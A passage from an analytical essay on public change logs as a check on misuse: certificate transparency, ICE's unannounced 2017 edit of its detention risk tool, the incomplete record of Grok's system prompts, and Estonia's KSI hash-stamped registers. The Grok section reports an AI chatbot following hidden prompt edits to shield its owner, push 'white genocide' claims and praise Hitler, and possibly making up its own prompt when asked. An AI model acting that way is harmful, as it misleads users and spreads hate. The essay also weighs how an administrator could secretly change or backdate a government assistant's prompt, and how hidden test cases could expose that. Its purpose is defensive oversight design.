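Nobody seems to have established what share of domain owners monitor the logs for their own names, but strangers do read them. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers placed new domain names in the logs as bait. Outsiders began to look up the names within minutes to a few hours. Some also scanned the servers for open ports, apparently looking for computers to attack.

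New entries can therefore get attention almost at once. But a stranger who sees a new certificate for jabber.ru cannot tell whether its operators ordered it, and may not care.

Domain owners have been slower. Even Mozilla, which makes Firefox and runs one of the root stores, took about three years to close jvehent's request to watch the logs for Mozilla's own domains, *Monitor the Certificate Transparency log for unexpected issuance of certificates*.

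Most owners who do monitor would need a specialised service, since the full stream of certificates is far too large to read. These services also miss certificates. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared five of them with 88 public logs, using about three million certificates, and found that none could guarantee a complete set for a given domain. In a later 52-day trial, *Certificate Transparency Revisited* compared six services with each other and identified 14 potential faults in their design or software. A missing alert is hard for a customer to notice, because the service also sends no alert when there is nothing to report. Anyone relying on monitors for a government log would do well to hire two and check that they agree.

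### Whether logging deters

If certificate companies behave better because they know that others can read their certificates, misissuance should have fallen as logging spread. Kumar and colleagues built a program with 220 automatic checks for whether a certificate follows the technical standards. They applied it to certificates that Firefox's root store trusted:

| Year | Certificates | With errors | Share with errors |
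|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

Most of this large improvement probably has causes other than logging. The number of faulty certificates fell by 88% between 2012 and 2015, when few companies had to log anything. The industry had adopted its Baseline Requirements in 2011, which may explain part of the fall. From 2015 to 2017 the number fell by only about a third. The share of certificates with errors fell much further because the total grew quickly, and much of that growth came from automated issuers that rarely make errors. Let's Encrypt, for example, had 37 million valid certificates in July 2017, of which 13 contained errors.

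All of this came before Chrome's general rule of April 2018. Comparing the periods before and after that date would not be a clean test either, because many companies were already logging by then. *SoK* (2023), a review of log-based transparency systems, reports that by 2018 more than 60% of Chrome users' encrypted connections came with promises from at least two logs.

A bigger problem is that most of these errors are formal, such as a missing field or an invalid name. The program cannot check whether a domain's owner requested the certificate. A well-formed certificate for google.com issued to an impostor could pass all 220 checks, so the table shows very little about the kind of misissuance that matters most here.

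Counts of known incidents don't settle the question either. *PKI Incident Reporting Trends* (2025) analysed 597 reports from Mozilla's public tracker, as part of a collection covering 2001 to the end of 2021. Because logging makes incidents easier to find, a rise in reports after 2018 could mean that companies were behaving worse or that more people were catching them.

Kumar and colleagues did find that, among companies with more than 100,000 certificates, those with more errors were more likely to lose browsers' trust. Small companies with high error rates attracted little discussion on Mozilla's mailing list. Fina's case fits this pattern, although it came years after the study. If punishment depends on someone taking an interest, a small and obscure issuer is less likely to be punished.

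Ristic, whose employer Red Sift sells log monitoring, argues that logs deter wrongdoers even when nobody is watching, because the entry stays public forever and an attacker cannot know who will read it. This is plausible for a company like Symantec, which had a business to lose, but the prospect of a permanent record evidently did not stop the jabber.ru interceptor. A certificate log shows the domain and the company that issued the certificate, but not the person who asked for it, so the interceptor could remain anonymous. An administrator who has to sign each log entry would not have that anonymity.

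## The US immigration tool that stopped recommending release

In June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests immigrants and holds them for deportation proceedings, changed the software that advises its officers on whom to detain. After the change, the software could no longer recommend release for anyone. ICE told its field offices by email but did not tell the public, and no rule required it to log the change the way certificate companies must log certificates.

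### How the tool worked

ICE officers across the country have used the software, called the Risk Classification Assessment, since 2013. For each person arrested, an officer enters answers to up to 178 questions, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Trump Administration Now Jails Nearly Every Immigrant It Arrests*. The questions cover subjects such as family and community ties, time in the country, work and criminal record. The software turns the answers into points and gives a low, medium or high rating to the risk that the person will miss later proceedings and to the risk that they will endanger the public. It also checks whether the law requires detention and whether the person has a special vulnerability, such as a disability.

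Fixed rules then convert the ratings into a recommendation. There were originally four:

- detain without bond
- release on bond, a sum of money that the person loses by failing to appear
- release without bond
- leave the decision to an ICE supervisor

A supervisor could accept or override the recommendation.

The tool was scoring software that used points and thresholds ICE set in what it called business rules. It did not learn from data, so ICE could change its recommendations by editing the rules. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published the rules for the first time. Evans and Koulish had also asked for the evidence behind the points, but received no documents showing where the scoring came from. By 2016, ICE had already rewritten the rules several times. It raised some criminal histories from low to moderate danger, partly to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool.

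It took the researchers years to get the rules. When they asked in 2014, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, answered that it had no such records. The researchers sued, and signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before President Trump took office. ICE changed the tool again less than five months later.

### Three changes

ICE removed the tool's bond recommendation in 2015, according to lawyers who later sued the agency. ICE's data support this, but in 2018 an ICE spokesman said the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility. A dated public log entry would have shown whether and when the agency made the change.

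The removal of the release recommendation is better documented. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, dates it to 5 June 2017. ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and the tool began recommending detention in more than 90% of cases.

The same update apparently changed the scoring too. Before the update, the tool added no points for someone who had crossed the border unlawfully in 2005. Afterwards it added 14, and a total of 10 was enough for a high-risk rating. Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues (2020), in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction*, inferred this from a scoring table that ICE had to hand over during their lawsuit.

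| Change | Took effect | Public by | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond recommendation removed | 2015 | February 2020 | up to 5 years |
| Release recommendation removed | 5 June 2017 | 20 June 2018 | 380 days |
| More points for unlawful entry | June 2017 | December 2020 | up to 3.5 years |

ICE announced the change openly to its own staff. On 6 June 2017 it sent its field offices an email headed "RCA Update", saying that the tool's recommendations would now comply with the president's executive orders on immigration. The public learned of the change a year later from Reuters. The department then confirmed it to Quartz and cited an executive order that called for an end to "catch and release", as ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reported.

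### How much of the fall came from the software

In New York, ICE released about 47% of the people it rated low risk between 2013 and early June 2017, and 3% from then until September 2019, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, a case page by the New York Civil Liberties Union. The counts behind these figures appear in the judge's ruling, Hellerstein (2020), *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*:

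| New York, people rated low on both risks | Before 6 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 874 | 322 |
| Released without bond | 348 | 9 |
| Bond set | 61 | 3 |
| Share released or given bond | 47% | 4% |

The 3% figure leaves out the three people given bond, so the like-for-like fall is from 47% to 4%. This may understate the change, because the update made a low rating harder to get, and the people who still got one should have been better candidates for release.

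The software should not be credited with the whole drop, because much else changed in 2017. In February, ICE instructed officers in a memo to grant release "sparingly". Officers began rejecting the tool's release recommendations that month, according to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, which describes the June update as formalising a shift that had already begun. In New York the decline probably began even earlier, since the office released around 40% of everyone it arrested in 2013 and 2014, but under 30% over the whole period up to June 2017.

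Hausman tried to isolate the update's effect by looking for a sudden change in the release rate on 5 June, the day it was introduced. People arrested just before and just after that date should have been much alike, so a jump between the two groups was probably due to the update. The share released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5% of all decisions. He could not separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of the new scores. The email to field offices went out at almost the same time and may also have influenced officers.

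If the update also halved releases among low-risk New Yorkers, their release rate would have fallen from 47% to about 23%, and something else must have caused the further fall to 4%. The update could have had a larger effect on this group, since the tool was most likely to recommend them for release. But in 2018 the tool recommended detention for only nine of the 128 lowest-risk people in New York. It referred the other 119 to supervisors, who detained nearly all of them, as BuzzFeed News reported.

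A 2015 Department of Homeland Security report found that by December 2013 the tool was recommending release only 0.6% of the time. Removing such a rare recommendation seems unlikely to have halved releases. But the rules changed in 2014 and 2015, and the two figures may cover different groups of people.

The tool influenced officers' decisions in one direction, toward detention. Before the update, officers overrode its release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. After the update, they disagreed with the tool slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose release. So some officers resisted a little, as soldiers and clerks sometimes did in earlier seizures of power, but their supervisors undid much of the effect.

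### What the court had to decide

The NYCLU asked ICE for its records on 24 July 2018, five weeks after the Reuters story. In the request, which is attached to *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (Austin, 2018), it complained that the unpublished changes left groups like it unsure how to advise people. ICE hardly responded, so the NYCLU sued in December and obtained the New York data through the lawsuit. On 28 February 2020, the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, filed a class action on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office had detained without bond.

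ICE denied having a policy of refusing release and said that officers still considered each person individually, but it did not deny changing the tool. It said the numbers were low because most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges (2,108 of 2,477 in the 2019 fiscal year) and because more people across the country were missing their hearings.

Judge Alvin Hellerstein was not persuaded, because ICE had not shown that either of these things changed abruptly around 2017, and the evidence suggested that it was arresting more people without criminal records. He concluded that the agency could not "credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". On 31 March 2020 he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full trial. It barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

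### A hidden change and a contested one

A log can show whether a change happened, but in the ICE case it was harder to determine whether the change was lawful.

If an administrator secretly deleted the signature check from the justice ministry's prompt and later denied it, the dispute would be mostly about facts, and a sound log could settle it. ICE's change was authorised but contested. Officials with the power to configure the tool changed it to carry out the president's orders, and their department admitted this when asked. The log entry would have been accurate and properly signed, but it would not have proved wrongdoing.

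The plaintiffs needed the results of about 20,000 decisions to show that ICE was probably breaking the law. Immigration law and ICE's regulations require officers to consider each person individually, and ICE did not argue that a blanket refusal would be legal. A log of administrative changes would not have contained those results, but lawyers could have used it to see which results to request and from what date.

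Under US administrative law, an agency that changes a policy generally has to acknowledge the change and give reasons for it, so failing to publish a change can be part of what makes it unlawful. If each log entry had to state a reason, the log would have shown from June 2017 that ICE changed the tool to carry out tougher enforcement orders. ICE would then have had a harder time telling a court in 2020 that nothing important had changed.

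This matters when sitting leaders try to usurp power, because they can usually make their changes look authorised. They issue an order, a technician carries it out and signs the entry, and the log correctly records that everyone followed the procedure. Courts or legislators still have to decide whether the order was illegal.

### What a public entry in June 2017 would have given

Lawyers would have had about an extra year. If the later steps had taken the same amount of time, the injunction would have come in mid-March 2019. The New York office was making roughly 240 detention decisions a month in this period, or nearly 3,000 over that year.

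Detainees could have used information about the update. The Intercept reported that ICE did not tell them how the tool had rated them, and gave them only a form saying it had decided to detain them. They then waited weeks or months to see an immigration judge. According to the class action, about 40% of the people ICE detained got bond when a judge considered it. A lawyer who knew about the update could have told a client that ICE's decision meant little and that it was worth preparing a bond application at once. A log entry about the update would not have revealed any detainee's score.

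The log entry would have needed to include the scoring table, or at least a readable description of the change, because a hash alone would not have shown the 14 points for old border crossings.

A record of the old rules would also have made the injunction easier to enforce. The court told ICE to return to its earlier standards, so someone had to work out what those standards were. In November 2020, an ICE official testified that the New York office had not, as far as she knew, tried to identify which practices had become stricter. It was still using the 2017 version of the tool. Its main response had been a worksheet on which officers wrote down their reasons, and nobody was assigned to review the completed sheets. In spring 2020 the office replaced the court's wording on the worksheet with vaguer language that the judge later rejected as "useless", and the official could not explain why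 the office had made the change.

An ordinary notice on ICE's website would have provided most of these benefits. Outsiders lacked ICE's old records, but nobody has shown that ICE altered them. Tamper evidence would have mattered mainly for the earlier scoring rules, because an agency under orders to restore old rules has a reason to misstate them.

A public entry would probably not have changed how officers behaved, because they had begun refusing release four months before the update, on instructions unrelated to software. Later events also suggest that publicity would not have been enough. In March 2022 ICE settled the case and agreed to consider release for everyone the settlement covered (The Bronx Defenders, *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*, 2022). It also had to give the plaintiffs' lawyers quarterly reports with information on the decision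 in each arrest (Documented, *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities*, 2022), which is far more than a change log would contain.

From then until February 2025, the New York office released 0.8% of the people it arrested and set bond for another 0.4%, a lower total than before the lawsuit. In mid-2025, eight years after the update, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement, Newsday reported. He ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day it failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. That July, ICE also issued new guidance on its legal authority to detain people, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*. A memo like that can reduce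 releases without any change to the software, so a log of changes to the tool would not include it.

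## Grok's public prompt record and the changes it left out

In May 2025 the AI company xAI promised to publish changes to the system prompts of its chatbot Grok, which answers questions on Elon Musk's social network X. ICE never made such a promise about its tool. No law required xAI to publish the changes, and the company decided what to publish and when. Some of the changes then went wrong in public, so outsiders could compare what xAI had disclosed with what it later admitted to running.

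A system prompt is text placed before every conversation with an AI model. xAI publishes its prompts as templates, which its software fills in each time. *Make The Prompt Public*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, reproduces the start of one. The template identifies the model as Grok 3 and lists its tools, but it includes the line about searching the web only if search is on, and the lines about remembering past conversations only if memory is on.

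### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, users of the newly released Grok 3 found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change thinking it would help, and that xAI reversed it once users reported it, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Its reviewers had apparently missed the change before a larger update. Users could read the instruction because xAI did not stop them from extracting the prompt, which Babuschkin said was deliberate.

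The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented this the same day. X then appears to have deleted many of the answers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

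xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and said that it had bypassed the company's review process. In the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could review "every prompt change". It also promised to stop employees from editing prompts without review and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not name the employee or publish the offending text. Grok gave users a version of the text when they asked, but AI Futures Project warns that the model may have made it up.

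### Sixteen hours in July

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added lines to the published prompt instructing Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, as PolitiFact reported. By the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, was covering users' complaints about the lines. As xAI had promised in May, the public could see the change, and within two days people were arguing about its exact wording. Another report, *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, cautioned that xAI might also have made changes it had not published.

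At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that runs before Grok's model and helps prepare its input. The update brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. It was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot later that day.

xAI explained itself on the night of 11 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Its engineers had removed parts of the instructions in turn to find out which ones caused the behaviour. They blamed three passages. One told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremists.

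The next day, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. On 10 July he had guessed that the published lines about biased media and political incorrectness were to blame. If xAI's explanation is right, he guessed wrong because the lines responsible were missing from the published history. An incomplete log can mislead even a careful investigator when it includes plausible causes and no sign that other changes were left out.

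Outsiders could not check xAI's explanation either. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that the prompt alone explained Grok's behavior, because small prompt edits don't make other companies' models produce Nazi rhetoric. On this view, Grok's training had made it unusually sensitive to such edits, which the prompt history would not show.

### Why the July lines were missing

xAI updated the record by hand. Willison called this "clearly not adequate" and asked the company to make the GitHub files update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. A manual record would probably have missed the May change too, because an employee who had just avoided the review process would hardly have gone on to post the edit on GitHub.

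Automatic updates might still have missed the July lines, because xAI was publishing templates and these lines reached the model through code elsewhere in the system. The same thing could happen at the justice ministry whose AI assistant reviews detention orders. If its prompt template has a slot for "current guidance" that the software fills from another file, someone could rewrite that file to say that unsigned orders are acceptable without changing the published template or its hash.

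To close this gap, the ministry would have to hash the finished text just before it enters the model. That text also contains the user's question and perhaps today's date, so its hash would change every time. The software would need to separate out the standing instructions and hash only those. Even then, an administrator could hide an instruction in a document that the assistant looks up for every case.

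A complete prompt log would also omit changes to the model's weights. In April 2025, Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other adjustment. When someone asked xAI to disclose such methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The AI Futures Project expects that a company with a patient plan to manipulate opinion would use training rather than the prompt. It therefore wants companies to also publish their model specs, the documents that set out the values they try to train into a model.

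### What outsiders did with the published prompts

The record sometimes let outsiders check xAI's account of a change. In mid-July 2025, xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. xAI announced a fix, and Willison was able to match the announcement to edits on GitHub, including a new instruction for Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis".

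The Decoder reported that The New York Times later used the old prompts to recreate earlier versions of Grok and asked them 41 political questions, including whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok replied that it couldn't answer that question without neutral statistics when given the 16 May prompt, but took a position when given the 6 July prompt.

A court could test a ministry's assistant in the same way. It would run a hundred detention orders through the assistant with the old prompt, then with the new one, and count how many missing signatures it flags each time. This would be much better evidence than the prompts' wording alone. As Tech Policy Press points out, a prompt shows what developers want a model to do, and its effects vary with the task and the model. The court would therefore need access to the model that was running at the time and need to repeat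 each test.

### A quiet change, and a record that stopped

In late October 2025, researchers in Lisbon began asking chatbots to score an ethnonationalist argument about migration and genes from 0 to 100 for scientific credibility. Mainstream biologists reject the argument. On Grok's website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. When the researchers repeated the test on 8–11 November, the website's scores were almost always between 70 and 75. Scores from Grok's API, the connection that other companies' software uses, averaged 24.8 in both rounds.

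*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) attributes the jump to a silent update of the website. On 7 November Musk had shared a post that cited sources inside xAI about a change to Grok's prompts, but the company provided no official documentation. The first two rounds were small and exploratory, and the researchers do not know what xAI changed. Still, such a large shift on the website, with none in the API, is hard to explain by chance.

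The public record lapsed soon afterwards. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed 18 November 2025, almost ten months earlier, as the date of the last update to its prompts. The company had updated several of its other projects on the site that August and September. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, had marked it "Inactive" in May but still described it as "actively updated". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, likewise credited xAI with releasing its prompts regularly, although it gave the last update as December 2025.

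xAI may not have changed any of these prompts in that time, but this seems unlikely for a product under active development. Either way, readers cannot tell an unchanged prompt from an abandoned record. Certificate logs avoid this problem because the operator has to keep signing new tree heads even when there is nothing to add. A government log could do the same with a signed "no changes" entry every day. In August, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) revealed a similar lapse at xAI's online encyclopedia.

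Anthropic has kept its record for longer. It has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging its changes to them. The Future of Life Institute found no such disclosure at the other seven companies it assessed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems, so he apparently no longer counted xAI.

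Anthropic's record also has gaps. It leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and it doesn't cover the API. The API gap matters for government because an agency that builds its own assistant would normally use an API and write its own prompt. In the Lisbon tests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the ethnonationalist argument in all 15 attempts on the website, but gave it 25 every time through the API. The next versions tested gave scores without refusing, and Scarso and colleagues knew of no public explanation for the change.

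### What a Git history proves

GitHub stores projects with Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. Each saved change, called a commit, contains a hash of the files and the hash of the previous commit. The commits form a chain like Haber and Stornetta's, so anyone who has copied the project can detect a later rewrite of the part they copied. By September 2026 GitHub users had made 500 copies of xAI's prompt repository, so xAI would have had trouble secretly rewriting old entries.

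The owner can still replace the public history with a new one. Later readers will see a consistent set of commits and will need someone with an older copy to reveal the replacement. No witness has to countersign a commit before people rely on it.

Git doesn't prove when a change happened either, because the person making a commit can set its date. Willison had an AI coding tool turn Anthropic's published prompts into a Git history with "fake git commit dates" so that he could browse the changes in order. A ministry could use the same feature to backdate an instruction. A court could detect the backdating if it had received each new hash on the day it was created.

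The simplest way to cheat is to leave the published history alone and run a different prompt. AI Futures Project thinks ordinary corporate law would mostly deal with this, because regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and because whistleblowers could come forward. That argument is fair for companies but much weaker for a government whose leaders control the prosecutors. A government log would therefore need a technical link to the running system, like the one Apple built for its private AI cloud.

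### How people noticed

| Change to Grok | In xAI's public record? | How outsiders noticed | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | No record yet | Users read the prompt | About a week at most |
| 14 May 2025: South Africa instruction | No record yet | Strange public answers | Same day |
| 6 July 2025: media "biased" | Yes | People read the record | Within two days |
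| 7 July 2025: old instructions return | No | Strange public answers | Less than a day |
| Early November 2025: website scores jump | No documentation | Researchers repeated a test | About eight months until publication |

The May change and the unpublished July change came to light quickly because Grok was posting bizarre answers to a huge audience. An assistant inside a ministry has no such audience. If someone deleted its instruction to flag unsigned detention orders, officials would see fewer flags and might think the paperwork had improved. The November change is the most similar to this case, and it became public only because three researchers had happened to ask the same question twice.

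Asking the assistant for its prompt would not be a reliable check. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its instructions. Willison later thought a display fault might explain this. When another user got Heavy to produce a prompt, Willison could not tell whether it was Heavy's own or the regular Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy might have found by searching.

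Grok is available to the US government. Hayden Field of The Verge wrote that federal agencies would be able to use xAI's models through a partnership with the Trump administration, but this does not show which agencies do. The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 list of the contents of xAI's GitHub repository included prompts for Grok's website and its features on X, and text that xAI places ahead of API requests, but no government version. If an agency uses the API, some of the text placed ahead of its requests might therefore be public, but any instructions that the agency or its contractor added would not be on GitHub.

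An inspector could borrow the Lisbon researchers' method by running the same set of detention orders with known defects through the ministry's assistant every night. If someone removed the assistant's signature check without logging the change, she would find out the next morning. The administrator must not be able to recognise the test orders, or he could have the assistant treat them differently. The test wouldn't identify who made the change, so she would still need the log for that.

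## Estonia's hash-protected state records

Git lets people put false dates on their changes, and xAI could stop updating its prompt record whenever it liked. Since 2012, Estonia has used a stricter method for some state records. When an official files a record, the Keyless Signatures Infrastructure (KSI) takes a hash of it and, within seconds, ties that hash to a particular time. A summary of all the hashes later appears in newspapers. If anyone then changes the record or tries to backdate a new one, the hashes won't match. Guardtime, an Estonian company, developed and operates KSI.

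### Why Estonia worried about its own administrators

In 2007, attackers flooded the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers with traffic. Such attacks make a service unavailable but don't alter its records. Changing the recorded owner of a house, for example, requires access to the property register, which its administrators already have.

Detecting changes to state registers is especially important in Estonia. Priisalu, a former head of the country's Information System Authority, writes in *Implementation of Blockchain technologies in Estonian government* that the registers are the primary source of people's rights and documents are secondary. Most state documents have no paper original, so if an administrator replaced an owner's name in a register, there might be no paper deed to contradict it.

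Guardtime's chief executive said that Toomas Hendrik Ilves, then Estonia's president, considered threats to the integrity of patient records the most serious in cyberspace, according to Brave New Coin's *e-Estonia initiative progresses with blockchain partnerships*. Changing the blood type in a patient's record could kill her, a graver harm than the loss of privacy if someone reads it.

Priisalu also points out that signature methods weaken with age, while the state has to be able to prove for decades that its records are authentic. With ordinary digital signatures, anyone who steals the key can also sign a new document and backdate it. KSI still uses keys to identify who submitted a record, but checking the record later doesn't depend on any key having stayed secret, which is why Guardtime calls the signatures keyless.

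### From a house sale to a newspaper

Suppose a clerk records the sale of a house at 10:15:07 on a Tuesday. Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja (2013), in *Keyless Signatures’ Infrastructure*, describe what the system does next:

1. The register's software hashes the record and sends the hash to a gateway, a server that is usually on the agency's own premises. The record itself stays in the register.
2. The gateway combines the hashes it has just received into a Merkle tree and sends the root to a server above it. That server does the same with the roots from many gateways, and so on up to a central cluster of machines in several European countries. The cluster produces one top hash per second for all of Guardtime's customers worldwide.
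3. The servers send back the neighbouring hashes that connect this record to that second's top hash. The register stores them as a token.
4. The top hash becomes the newest leaf of a second tree, called the hash calendar, which grows by one leaf a second. A leaf's position in the calendar gives its time.
5. From time to time, Guardtime publishes the top hash of the whole calendar in "widely witnessed media". These have included newspapers such as the Financial Times.

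A court can check the sale a year later. It hashes the record, combines the result with the hashes in the token to get the top hash for 10:15:07, and continues through the calendar to the value in the newspaper. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a calendar covering one year adds only about 25 hashes to the calculation. If someone has changed the buyer's name, the court will get a different value from the printed one.

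Backdating fails for a similar reason. To insert a false record of a sale last spring, a forger would have to find hashes that link it to a value already in print. Buldas and colleagues cite proofs that this is infeasible if the hash function is sound and the tree's size is limited.

All of a newspaper's readers see the same printed value, so if Guardtime showed one calendar to a ministry and a different one to a court, at least one would not match it. Unlike the witnesses that countersign tree heads, a newspaper doesn't check whether the new value is consistent with the last one. As with Surety's notices in the New York Times, even a government that controls the police, the courts and Guardtime's offices could not recall the printed copies.

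That protection starts only when the newspaper publishes the calendar's hash. If this happens once a month, a usurper could take power between two issues. Until the next issue, a court would have to rely on the copies of the calendar that Guardtime distributes to its customers' gateways. These copies are useful evidence if some customers are abroad and the usurper can't pressure them.

The state also depends on Guardtime to keep the service going. *Failures of public key infrastructure* (2024), a survey of such systems, criticises Estonia for putting a company in control of critical infrastructure with few opportunities to change it. The survey confuses KSI with Estonia's identity cards, which use ordinary keys, but the concern about dependence is reasonable. If Guardtime closed, the register could get no new tokens. Old records would be safer, because anyone with a complete chain of hashes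 and the newspaper can repeat the calculation without Guardtime.

### What a valid token cannot rule out

Certificate Transparency depends on a list of entries that outsiders can read, and KSI has no such list. The KSI calendar contains one hash per second and no information about the records behind those hashes. Gateways even send the same amount of traffic whether an agency has filed one record or thousands. This protects confidential work, but it also leaves outside monitors without entries to check.

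If someone deletes the record of the house sale together with its token, the calendar will still be valid. The gap would be detectable only if the register linked its entries, for example by putting each entry's hash into the next one, and an outsider held a recent token for the whole sequence.

An official could also prepare two versions of a record in advance. Suppose she gets tokens on the same morning for two versions of the justice ministry's system prompt, one that tells the assistant to flag unsigned detention orders and one that doesn't. The ministry runs the second version. If a court asks a year later which prompt was in use, she shows it the first version, with a genuine token from the right date. A public list containing both versions would reveal that she had prepared an alternative.

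e-Estonia's *KSI blockchain*, a promotional page from the government's digital showcase, states that no one, not even the government, could alter protected data undetected. This is too strong. It holds for an altered record if somebody outside the agency has the original token and actually checks it.

### The registers it protects

Guardtime lists nine state systems that use KSI, but the list is undated, so some of them may have changed since:

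- the surveillance information system
- the register of laws and regulations
- official state announcements
- health records
- the property register
- the population register
- the business register
- the succession register, which covers wills and inheritance
- the digital court system

Accounts differ on which state records received hash protection first. ForkLog quotes a PwC report that names the succession register, in 2012, while Priisalu says the work started with official announcements and the register of marital property. ForkLog also notes that people often describe X-Road, the network over which Estonian agencies exchange data, as a blockchain, although the institute that develops it says it isn't one. Claims that a blockchain protects the whole Estonian state are therefore exaggerated.

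Most of the systems on the list hold data, such as who owns a house or what a law says. Priisalu's slides also include activity records, because investigators need reliable evidence of what people did on a system. These records are closer to a log of administrative changes. Officials who spied on someone unlawfully would have a strong motive to alter the surveillance system's records.

Guardtime's list includes no government AI system. Neither e-Estonia's page on KSI nor the Information System Authority's page on residents' access to their data mentions recording changes to prompts, model weights or software settings. Estonia may record such changes internally, but it doesn't appear to advertise it. Doing so would pose little technical difficulty, because KSI can make a token for any file, including a prompt. The ministry would still need a separate way to show that its assistant was running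 that prompt.

### Little evidence of tampering caught

e-Estonia names no case in which a mismatched hash exposed an altered state record, and neither does Guardtime's list of registers. Invest in Estonia's *KSI blockchain provides truth over trust* comes from the state's investment agency but relies on a Guardtime manager for its claims. Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja all worked at Guardtime, although two of them also had posts at Tallinn University of Technology. Their paper reports how quickly the service returned tokens during its expansion to Japan. It doesn't test whether a register notices when someone changes a record.

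The lack of public cases is hard to interpret. Administrators may have left the records alone because they expected to be caught. Agencies may also have dealt with tampering quietly, or may rarely check their tokens. The mathematics gives good reason to think that a check would reveal an altered record, but it doesn't show how often anyone runs one. Estonia could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many checks are run each year and how many fail. It could also let an outside tester alter some dummy records and measure how long the register takes to raise an alarm.

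### Who has looked at my data?

KSI can't reveal that an official read a neighbour's file out of curiosity, because reading a file doesn't change it. This kind of misuse was common enough that the Estonian Data Protection Inspectorate opened 34 proceedings over illegal use of the population register in 2012. The fines ranged from 20 to 400 euros, according to its *Estonian data watchdog worried about misuse of population register* (2013).

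Since 2017, residents have been able to log in to the state portal and use a separate service, the Data Tracker, to see which agencies have viewed their data. e-Estonia reported that the service covered four core databases early on. It now covers 22. The Information System Authority's official description, *Data Tracker*, doesn't mention hashes or KSI, so residents have to trust the agencies to report their queries honestly.

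The tracker has an advantage over certificate logs read by strangers, because residents know their own affairs. A woman who hasn't seen a doctor for a year can tell that a clinic's lookup of her records is odd.

Residents did find unexplained queries like this. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reported that state systems were automatically making illegal queries, and that the tracker had revealed that many institutions' software used an overly broad type of query. A person who passed on the same data by hand could have been fined 1,200 euros. This is the clearest documented case of the tracker exposing misuse, which was caused by badly configured software.

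Justice and digital affairs minister Liisa Pakosta has said the tracker also helped identify several other cases of misuse and a cyberattack, but Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) gives no details.

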